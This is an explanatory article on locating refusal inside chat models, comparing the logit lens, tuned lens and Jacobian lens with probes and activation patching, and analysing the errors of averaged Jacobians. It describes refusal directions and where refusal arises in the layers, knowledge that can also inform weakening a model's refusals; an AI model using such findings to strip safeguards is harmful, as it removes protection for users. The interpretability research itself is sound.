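# Locating refusal inside language models with the logit lens and averaged Jacobians

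## Refusal, transformer layers and four meanings of "where the decision is made"

In a refusal, a chat model declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, and to answer ordinary ones. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, want to know where in the computation refusal arises. Chat models are stacks of layers, often several dozen, and papers on refusal regularly name one layer or a band of layers as the place where refusal arises.

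Those claims rest on different methods. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate the model's internal state at each layer into words, so a reader can see at which layer words of refusal appear. Linear probes are classifiers that use the internal state to predict whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it. Other experiments alter the internal state and check whether the reply changes. Each method can identify a layer, but the layers may correspond to different events.

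### From a request to the first word of the reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special control symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library, explains that a conversation is still one sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the messages into that sequence. It puts control tokens around the user's message and often ends with tokens that open the assistant's turn. The model's reply is its continuation of that sequence.

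The running example is a pair of requests from *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat: "Tell me how to make a bomb." and "Tell me how to make a pie." That model's template puts one marker before the instruction and another after it.

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Every layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. At each token position, the running total is the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which all the layers use to pass information to one another and which does no processing itself.

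A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and its MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

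where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as layer $l$ begins. The subscript $1{:}i$ matters for what follows. Attention at position $i$ draws only on that position and earlier ones, never on later ones.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, a fixed table with one row per vocabulary token. The result is one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model outputs either the most probable token or one sampled from those probabilities. It appends that token to the sequence and runs again to produce the next one.

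The two requests are identical up to "Tell me how to make a". Attention never draws on later tokens, so the residual-stream vectors at those positions are also identical in every layer. The runs first differ at "bomb" and "pie", where the input vectors differ before any layer has run. The last token of the prompt, which belongs to the template, is the same in both cases and starts from the same vector, so any later difference there must have arrived through attention. The model converts the final-layer vector at this position into the first token of its reply. Somewhere between the input vectors at "bomb" and "pie" and that final vector, the difference between the two words has to turn into a difference between declining and answering.

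### The refusal score

To follow that change one needs a number for how far the model leans towards refusing. *Refusal mechanisms* uses the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the final prompt position. This is the refusal score: positive when the refusal token outscores the compliance token, negative when it falls short. Suppose, with invented figures and a vocabulary of only four tokens, that the model gives these logits:

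| Candidate first token | "… make a bomb" | "… make a pie" |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 15 | 9 |
| "Sorry" | 13 | 6 |
| "Sure" | 9 | 13 |
| "Here" | 8 | 12 |
| Refusal score ("Sorry" minus "Sure") | +4 | −7 |

A logit difference of 4 makes "Sorry" about 55 times as probable as "Sure", because softmax exponentiates the logits and $e^4 \approx 55$. The score separates the two requests cleanly. But the most probable token in the first column is "I" rather than "Sorry", presumably as the start of "I cannot". Real models also begin refusals this way. Arditi and colleagues list "I cannot" as a typical refusal opening for Llama-2. "I" is hard to use as a sign of refusal, though, because "I'd be happy to help" also starts with it.

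Their own measure is the log-odds of refusal, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of a chosen set of refusal tokens and the probability of all other tokens. With "I" and "Sorry" in the set, the figures above give +5.8 for the bomb request and −4.3 for the pie request. Without "I", the bomb request scores −2.0, which would count as an answer. So any statement about when refusal becomes more likely than answering depends on which tokens the researcher counted as refusal.

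Arditi and colleagues call this log-odds measure the "refusal metric". They use "refusal score" for a 0-or-1 label that records whether a full written reply contains any phrase from a list. The refusal metric is quick to compute because it doesn't require a written reply, but it covers only the first token, so it would mistake a reply that opens with "Sure" and then refuses for compliance.

### A location has two coordinates

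Every layer updates a vector at every token position, so the model's internal states form a grid with layers as rows and token positions as columns. "Layer 14" refers to a whole row. A claim about a location must also specify the readout position, the token at which the researcher applies the lens or probe.

The usual choice is the last prompt token, because the model's first reply token is predicted from there, but practice varies even within a single paper. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes activations (the internal vectors) at the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and at the fifth token from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama 3 template, that token is the marker that closes the user's turn, directly after the instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of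 the template. Both positions can attend to the full instruction, so a difference between them cannot come from one position lacking part of it.

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models and papers. Layer 12 is more than a third of the way through a 32-layer model but less than a sixth of the way through an 80-layer one. Papers also differ on whether a layer's number refers to the vector going in or coming out, so two papers can give the same vector layer numbers that differ by one.

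An ordinary chat model starts its visible answer with the first token it generates, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) places the decision at the boundary between prompt and reply. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought first, so the decision could fall at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the chain of thought, or at the step from the chain of thought to the answer. Each token the model writes adds a column to the grid of layers and token positions.

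### Four events that go by one name

A paper that locates refusal at some layer may mean that harm has become recognisable there. To test this, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at a chosen position, and trains a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. If it succeeds on new requests, the activations contain information that separates the groups, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The choice of new requests matters because a probe applied at the word "bomb" could succeed before the first layer by detecting the word alone, which would not show that the model recognises harm.

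The coming refusal may also become predictable at some layer. The same kind of probe can test this if it is trained on requests labelled refused or answered instead of harmful or harmless. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies emotional wording that makes models refuse too much, trains one such probe per layer at the final input position. It selects the layer with the highest ROC-AUC as the "refusal-sensitive layer". ROC-AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Prediction works best at the selected layer, but it may already work at a much earlier one.

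Labels for harm and refusal differ only when a model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. Models sometimes do both. Zhao and colleagues give "how to kill the lights in my room?" as an example of a harmless request that might be refused. On a dataset without such cases, the two sets of labels are identical, so no probe could reveal whether it has detected harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues remove exactly these cases from their test and validation prompts, filtering out harmful requests that the refusal metric predicts the model will answer and harmless ones it predicts the model will refuse. They compute their "refusal direction" as the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the same name for a difference between refused and non-refused prompts.

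In a third sense, refusal is "decided" once changing the activations from some layer on no longer changes the outcome. Testing this requires intervening in the computation, which neither kind of probe does. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) applies this logic to a Llama model at layers 8, 12, 14 and 16. Under the paper's rule, the decision "crystallizes" before layer 16 if removing harmful content shifts refusal consistently at the earlier layers but has no consistent effect at layer 16.

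This sense is closest to the ordinary meaning of "decision", but it is incomplete unless we specify what the researcher changed and where. Replacing the entire vector at the last prompt token can flip the outcome at any layer, including the last, because the output depends on that vector alone. By that test, no refusal is settled early. If the researcher instead replaces the vector at "bomb" with the one at "pie", the effect must fade at some layer, once attention has carried the relevant information to later positions. The point of no return for a prompt therefore depends on the kind of change.

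Finally, a refusal word may become the top-ranked token. At the last layer, this is the model's output. At earlier layers, ranking the tokens requires a lens, because the model doesn't apply the unembedding matrix there. The logit lens applies that matrix directly to the activation. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced this lens, describes the result as a list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, on average across contexts.

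Several papers divide the process along similar lines. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) uses three stages that it credits to Lee and colleagues: detection of harm in the input, aggregation along a refusal direction, and expression in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) separately measures where harm is detectable, where the model commits to refusing or complying, and where it writes the refusal into its output. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses a different question, which layers store the refusal behaviour, by transplanting weights, the fixed parameters that training produces. The paper notes that this shows where the information is stored but leaves open how the model computes with it.

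### Why the four layers can differ

An invented model illustrates the gaps. Its residual stream holds four numbers per token: H for harm, P for a permitted purpose (such as teaching chemistry), R for refusal and W for wording. The unembedding matrix uses only W, and "Sorry" outranks "Sure" when W is above zero. On every prompt, W starts at −1 and the other three start at 0. Only four layers change these numbers.

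| Layer | What the layer does | What becomes true after it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sets H and P to 0 or 1 at the last instruction token | A probe can recognise harm |
| 12 | Copies H and P to the last prompt token | A probe there can predict the refusal |
| 16 | Sets R to 1 at the last prompt token if H is 1 and P is 0 | Erasing H no longer changes the reply |
| 25 | Adds 3 × R to W | "Sorry" outranks "Sure" |

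The row for layer 12 is unusual because a probe there does part of the computation itself. After this layer, the probe can predict every refusal by computing H − P, which equals 1 for exactly the requests the model will refuse, but the model doesn't combine the two numbers until four layers later.

Between layers 16 and 25, by contrast, erasing H no longer makes a difference, but a word readout still ranks "Sure" first because nothing has changed W. Someone who relied on that readout would place the refusal nine layers too late. Setting R back to 0 at layer 20 would still produce an answer instead of a refusal, so even at that layer the refusal is settled only in the sense that erasing H can't change it.

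Real models are far messier than this, with thousands of numbers per vector and many layers that each contribute a little. They also need not keep the same order. A refusal word could rank first at a middle layer and fall behind later, or rank first while a change elsewhere could still overturn the result. The architecture guarantees only that the ranking at the last layer and last position is the model's actual output.

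### Readouts and interventions

These distinctions matter in practice because readouts take much less compute than patching. A readout takes one run of the model per prompt, plus a small calculation at each layer. Patching one grid cell at a time takes one run per cell, or 640 runs for a single pair of requests with a 20-token prompt and a 32-layer model. Readouts also produce words or scores that are easy to scan, and readers may mistake the layer where "Sorry" appears for the layer where refusal is decided.

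A linear readout, which takes little compute, could replace an intervention if the layer it points to reliably matched the layer at which some specified change stops affecting the reply, including on prompts where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide. In the invented model the layers don't match, because the refusal probe is four layers early and the word readout is nine layers late. Whether they match in real models has to be tested. Even a perfect match on the bomb request would cover only one prompt, and researchers are often interested in the model's disposition to refuse, meaning what it would do across a range of requests and contexts.

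## How the three lenses turn a hidden state into words

A transformer turns a vector into word scores by applying the final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$. All three lenses reuse these two steps on $h_\ell$, the residual-stream vector at an earlier layer $\ell$ and some readout position, but each lens first applies a different map to that vector.

| Lens | Readout | Map applied first |
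|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$ | None |
| Tuned lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$ | A matrix and an offset, which training fits to the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$ | The averaged Jacobian of the later layers |

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

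The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, takes the vector at one layer and position, and applies the final normalisation and $W_U$ to it, skipping any remaining layers. Repeating this at every layer gives a ranked word list and a refusal score for each layer, although the model itself computes only the last score.

The shortcut has some justification because the final vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions, so it misses little near the end of the model and more at earlier layers. It also assumes that directions keep their meaning across layers, but the direction that $W_U$ turns into "Sorry" at the last layer may represent something unrelated at layer 10.

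Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2023 with the tuned lens. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the readout's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicts the output well from early layers, but it can learn any correlation that improves its predictions. Suppose a direction at layer 10 is active whenever a refusal is coming, and no later layer uses it. The tuned lens can still learn to translate that direction as "Sorry". So if it ranks "Sorry" first at layer 10, that shows only that the refusal is predictable there, which a probe trained on refused and answered prompts would also show.

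### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses derivatives where the tuned lens uses training. If one number in $h_\ell$ changes slightly, every number in the final-layer vector shifts by some amount. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities: row $i$, column $j$ holds the change in final coordinate $i$ per unit of change in coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$. Attention carries the change to later positions too, so there is a separate Jacobian for each source position $t$ and each target position $t'$ at or after it. The J-lens uses their average:

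$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. The average should keep the general part, but it also introduces errors, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses mathematically.

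If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and the formula becomes the logit lens. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, checked this in code and found a difference of exactly zero between the two. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that the remaining layers, on average, leave every direction unchanged. This is true at the last layer, because no layers remain.

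An invented example with two-number vectors shows how far the two lenses can disagree. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 1) for "Sorry", and let

$$h = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens scores "Sure" at 1 and "Sorry" at 0, a refusal score of −1. The J-lens scores "Sure" at 0.2 and "Sorry" at 0.9, a refusal score of +0.7. The sign changes because of the first column of $J$. On average, the later layers remove four fifths of the first coordinate and add 0.9 times its original value to the second, so a vector that looks like "Sure" at this layer usually ends up as "Sorry". We can't be certain from either score what the model will say on a given prompt, because the later layers may behave quite differently there from their average.

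### How to estimate the averaged Jacobian

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the derivative of one number with respect to every internal value in a single backward pass. A full Jacobian therefore needs one pass for each number in the final vector, whose length is the model's width. The published pseudocode follows.

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the residual-stream vectors at every layer.
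2. Pick one coordinate of the final vector, add up its values over all token positions, and backpropagate from that sum. At each layer and source position, this gives the effect on the chosen coordinate at the current position and all later ones. Earlier positions contribute nothing, because attention never draws on later tokens.
3. Average the result over source positions. This is one row of the matrix, and the same pass produces it for every layer.
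4. Do the same for every other coordinate to fill in the remaining rows.
5. Average the finished matrices over 1,000 texts from a corpus that resembles pretraining data.

The formula averages over target positions, while the code sums over them. *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's companion code, documents the sum, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to a different architecture, Mamba, includes it in the lens's definition. A text of 128 tokens has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 pairs of source and target positions. Averaging over pairs divides the total by 8,256, but the code divides it by only 128. Every entry in the code's matrix is therefore 64.5 times as large.

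Final normalisation removes that factor. In many current models this step divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so multiplying the vector by 64.5 first doesn't change the result. In the example, (0.2, 0.9) and (12.9, 58.05) normalise to the same vector and give identical word probabilities. The factor is visible at the last layer, where the true Jacobian is the identity. *JLence* averages over pairs and gets $2/(S+1)$ times the identity for texts of $S$ tokens, while the sum gives the identity.

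The equivalence depends on equal text lengths and equal weight for every pair. Averaging over targets separately for each source position would give more weight to pairs near the end of the text, and the matrix would change by more than a constant factor. Scale also matters when a researcher adds a lens direction to an activation, because nothing rescales the direction before the next layer. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses these directions as coordinates for passing information between models, avoids this problem by scaling each direction to length one.

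Fitting the averaged Jacobians takes one backward pass per coordinate per prompt, according to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's walk-through. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, that is about 4.1 million passes over 1,000 texts. Implementations reduce the number of passes by handling many coordinates at once. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* fits a model of about 950 billion parameters with 250 prompts, and batches of 64 coordinates reduce the passes per prompt from 6,144 to 96. *jspace-lenses* fits a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 40 prompts at about nine minutes each, or roughly six hours in total. Once the matrices are computed, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer, and anyone with the same model can reuse them.

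### How the lenses compare on hidden intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts where the model has to work out something it never writes. One such prompt requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top J-lens word goes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increases. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below 58 per cent of the model's depth it gives only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent onward and never puts "Mars" first. (The paper gives depth as a percentage and samples 25 evenly spaced layers, so neighbouring readings are about four points apart.)

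The scored version uses six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept, a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The researchers read each lens at one chosen position and count the concept as recovered if it ranks among the top $k$ words at any layer, then combine the results over many values of $k$.

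The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop questions and associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token at the readout position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the output reveals little.

They also tested whether the directions matter to the computation. Each lens assigns a direction to the intermediate word. On the multi-hop prompts, removing the J-lens direction from the activation changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping directions also worked best with the J-lens. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions,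 such swaps put the intended new answer first in 54 per cent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The J-lens has a built-in advantage here because its directions come from derivatives of the output. However, the swapped word is an intermediate step, not the answer, so the definition alone would not guarantee a 70 per cent success rate.

None of this shows whether a lens places a concept at the right layer, because the recovery score gives full credit for a concept that appears at any depth. An arithmetic prompt, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", gives better evidence on depth in Opus 4.5. In the J-lens readout, 21 ranks first at about 71 per cent depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching identified the same depths. This is encouraging, but the test covers only arithmetic with a fixed order of steps.

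In open models, a word can appear many layers earlier with one lens than with another. *JLence* asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9b, "Paris" reaches first place at layer 25 with the J-lens and at layer 31 with the logit lens. The gap is wider in Qwen2.5-7B. With the J-lens, "Paris" is in the top 100 by layers 8 to 10, while with the logit lens it ranks below 50,000 through the middle layers and appears only around layer 22. Anyone who reports that an answer "appears at layer 25" therefore has to specify the lens and the rank that counts as appearing.

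The J-lens does worst on the simplest test, agreement with the model's own next-token probabilities. On Sonnet 4.5 it does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because they want to see the computation rather than an early forecast of its result. Outside results vary with model size. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on 60 held-out prompts. In *JLence*, the logit lens matches or beats the J-lens in the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the J-lens does better there in the 7-billion-parameter version. At layer 19 of the larger model, for example, the J-lens's top word matches the model's final prediction 10.7 per cent of the time, against 2.7 per cent for the logit lens.

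This weakness matters for refusal because "Sorry" or "I" is a candidate for the next word at the last prompt token, so reading it there is closer to next-token prediction than to recovering a hidden intermediate. A word such as "dangerous", which the model may never write, is more like the intermediates in the six sets. The J-lens's measured advantage applies to words of this kind, but that is an extrapolation because none of the six sets involves refusals. The people who ran the comparison also designed the method and work for the company whose models they tested. The scored comparisons don't include the paper's safety-related readouts.

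### Variants of the recipe

The Jacobian lens is a family of estimators, and two lenses built from the same paper may target different layers. The formula refers to the final layer, which the pseudocode uses by default, as does the Inkling lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the default derivative stops at the penultimate layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction.

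Another variant freezes the attention pattern. A small change to $h_\ell$ can alter both what an attention head copies and which positions it copies from, and freezing the pattern removes the second effect. Other variants restrict the target positions. The same-position version measures only the effect on the token predicted at that position, while the future-only version measures only effects on later tokens. The default combines both, so at the last prompt token it can rank a word highly because the vector tends to bring that word up several tokens into the reply, even if the reply opens with something else.

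On Sonnet 4.5 these choices made little difference to the scores. The penultimate target with a plain mean was slightly better at recovering intermediates, and frozen attention sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought only modest gains. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, about 100 prompts are usable. These results compare averages over whole prompt sets, so they do not show that the variants would put "Sorry" at the same layer on any particular request.

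### Where in the model the readouts make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers. In the layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of depth, they contain abstract words that persist from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues call these the workspace layers, after global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which a small store of information is available to many brain processes at once. In the last few layers, the output layers, the readouts show the next token instead.

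Several statistics change at about the same two depths. At the shallower depth, readouts start to concentrate on a few words, the top word starts to carry over between neighbouring positions, and the lens's directions spread from a small subspace to most of the residual stream. At the deeper one, the readouts' agreement with the model's next token rises sharply. In some other models, these changes are more gradual.

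All of those statistics come from the J-lens itself, so the lower boundary could be the depth at which the lens begins to work. One experiment avoids this circularity by measuring activations directly. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, then measured how close each layer's activation was to that of either country. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38 per cent of depth, it sat near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This suggests that the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain something it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open. If refusal words are missing from the first third of a model, the lens may just be unable to show them there.

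The lenses' agreement with one another also depends on depth:

- **Below about a third:** the lenses disagree, and none gives meaningful words. The tuned lens still predicts the output somewhat better than the logit lens, but nearly all of that comes from its offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.
- **From 38 to 58 per cent:** the J-lens recovers many intermediates that the logit lens misses.
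- **From 62 to 92 per cent:** the logit lens increasingly agrees with the J-lens, while the tuned lens keeps reporting the eventual output.
- **In the last few layers:** all three converge.

If the same proportions hold in a 32-layer chat model, which is a guess, the J-lens and logit lens readings of refusal would differ most between roughly layers 12 and 19.

### J-lens vectors and the J-space

A researcher can also score a single token instead of ranking the whole vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. The inner product of $h_\ell$ with the "Sorry" vector is the J-lens score for "Sorry", up to the scaling that normalisation applies. In the example, the J-lens vectors are (0.2, 0) for "Sure" and (0.9, 1) for "Sorry", and their inner products with $h_\ell = (1, 0)$ are 0.2 and 0.9, as before.

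Final normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which implementations handle differently. *J-Comm* builds the gain into the vectors, which can change their direction. A J-lens vector is also not exactly the average effect of an activation on a word's logit. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the derivative of the normalisation step depends on the context, so averaging the Jacobians first gives a different result from averaging the logit derivatives.

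Each token has one vector, so anything without a single-token name is left out. For instance, the J-lens shows "blackmail" only as "black". This is awkward for refusals that open with "I cannot", which takes more than one token.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can't all be perpendicular. An activation that scores high on one word will also score high on words with similar vectors. To get a less redundant list, Gurnee and colleagues use sparse decomposition, which searches for a small set of J-lens vectors whose positively weighted sum best approximates the activation.

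The two methods can disagree completely. In the example, the ranked readout puts "Sorry" first, but the best decomposition is "Sure" alone, because (1, 0) is exactly five times the "Sure" vector. Adding the "Sure" vector to the activation would raise the "Sorry" score by 0.18 and the "Sure" score by only 0.04. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but they show that "this activation contains 'Sorry'" can mean either a high score or a large weight in a decomposition, and that adding one word's vector can raise another word's score more.

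The J-space is the set of all points that such a decomposition can reach exactly with a limited number of vectors, typically at most 25. It is not a linear subspace, which would have to contain every sum and multiple of its points. Adding two points built from 25 vectors each can require 50, and multiplying by −1 makes the weights negative. In the two-number example with a limit of one vector, the J-space consists of two rays from the origin, one along (0.2, 0) and one along (0.9, 1). The sum of these two vectors, (1.1, 1), lies on neither ray. The limit is necessary because the J-lens vectors together typically span the whole residual stream, so without it every activation would qualify.

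An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. On Sonnet 4.5, this component accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, so most of what the model computes lies outside the J-space. The component still strongly affects what the model says. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category and then name it, and the researchers swapped its representation of that item for that of another item. The new item was among the top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped only the J-space components, but in only 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, which held about 93 per cent of the variance.

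## What averaging the Jacobian leaves out

A Jacobian describes small changes around one state. Let $f$ stand for the layers after layer $\ell$, so that $f(h)$ is the final vector they produce from the activation $h$. The first-order Taylor expansion around a state $h_0$ is

$$f(h_0 + \delta) \approx f(h_0) + J_f(h_0)\,\delta,$$

and the approximation becomes exact as the change $\delta$ shrinks to zero. The Jacobian lens uses the same kind of matrix for a different job. It replaces $J_f(h_0)$, which belongs to one state, with an average over many texts. It multiplies the whole activation by that average instead of a small change, and it drops the starting value $f(h_0)$. The result would equal the final vector if the remaining layers amounted to one fixed matrix. Real layers contain thresholds, gates and attention patterns that depend on the prompt, so the reading contains errors, and some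 of them fall heavily on refusal.

### When the average slope is the best straight line

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, which Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, gives a reason to expect that an average of slopes might still work. They compare the averaged Jacobian with the matrix that a least-squares regression would choose. Regression looks for the $W$ and $b$ that make $Wh + b$ as close as possible to $f(h)$ over the whole distribution of activations. The solution is

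$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,S^{-1}, \qquad b^* = \mathbb{E}[f(h)] - W^*\,\mathbb{E}[h],$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. No derivatives appear in it. A result that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981 connects the two, and the one-dimensional case shows how. If $h$ has probability density $p$, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = -\mathbb{E}\!\left[f(h)\,\frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}\right].$$

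For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio $p'(h)/p(h)$ is $-(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The right-hand side then becomes $\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]/\sigma^2$. This is the covariance of $f(h)$ and $h$ divided by the variance of $h$, which is the regression slope. The same argument works with vectors, so if activations are Gaussian and $f$ is differentiable and doesn't grow too fast, the averaged Jacobian is exactly $W^*$, however curved $f$ is.

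The equality fails when activations are non-Gaussian and $f$ is curved, but not when only one of these is true. If $f$ is linear, for example, its slope is the same everywhere, so any average recovers it. For $f(h) = h^3$, where $h$ has mean zero and variance one, the average slope is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2] = 3$ whatever the distribution, while the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$. The regression slope is 3 for a Gaussian but 6 for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, so in the Laplace case the averaged derivative is half the regression slope.

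Transformer activations have heavy tails. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the Gaussian argument for this reason in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, noting that a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Anthropic's code leaves out some of the most unusual activations by skipping the first 16 positions of each text, because attention heads treat those positions unusually, according to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. That may help, but Stein's result doesn't specify how close to Gaussian the activations need to be.

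### Regression and derivatives when context matters

Stein's result also assumes that $h$ alone determines the output. In a transformer it doesn't, because later layers bring in information from other token positions, and much of that information is related to what $h$ already contains. Let $h$ be the strength of a harm signal at the readout position, $c$ whatever the later layers add from elsewhere in the prompt, and $y$ the resulting logit of "Sorry". Suppose that

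$$y = 0.5h + c,$$

and that $c$ rises by 0.8 on average for each unit of $h$, because both depend on the same request. A regression of $y$ on $h$ across many prompts finds a slope of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. A derivative holds $c$ fixed and finds 0.5. The two numbers differ even if every quantity is perfectly Gaussian.

The lens averages derivatives of the second kind, because backpropagation computes the effect of changing one position with the other positions at that layer held fixed. So 0.5 is the right number for predicting how altering $h$ would change the reply, and 1.3 is the right one for guessing the reply from $h$.

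The tuned lens learns something close to 1.3, which is why it went straight to the answer on the Mars prompt. The J-lens is less prone to this mistake, but for the same reason it predicts the model's output less accurately.

### The error of a reading

An exact formula combines these effects. Write $J$ for the averaged Jacobian and $y$ for the final vector, which may depend on context as well as on $h$. The difference between the final vector and the reading splits into three parts:

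$$y - Jh = \underbrace{(y - W^*h - b^*)}_{\text{what no straight line can fit}} + \underbrace{(W^* - J)(h - \mathbb{E}[h])}_{\text{wrong slope}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[y] - J\,\mathbb{E}[h])}_{\text{missing constant}}.$$

Regression guarantees that the first part averages zero and has no correlation with $h$. The second part also averages zero, and the third is the same for every activation. When we square the sum and take the average, all the cross terms therefore vanish:

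$$\mathbb{E}\|y - Jh\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|y - W^*h - b^*\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left[(W^* - J)\,S\,(W^* - J)^\top\right] + \big\|\mathbb{E}[y] - J\,\mathbb{E}[h]\big\|^2.$$

If $y = f(h)$, so that context plays no part, the first term comes only from curvature. In the example with slopes 1.3 and 0.5, if $h$ has mean 2 and variance 1, and $c$ equals $0.8h$ plus noise with variance 0.1, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. The third is (2.6 − 1.0)² = 2.56, because the average logit is 2.6 and the lens gives 1.0 at the average activation. The missing constant accounts for more than three quarters of the total error of 3.3.

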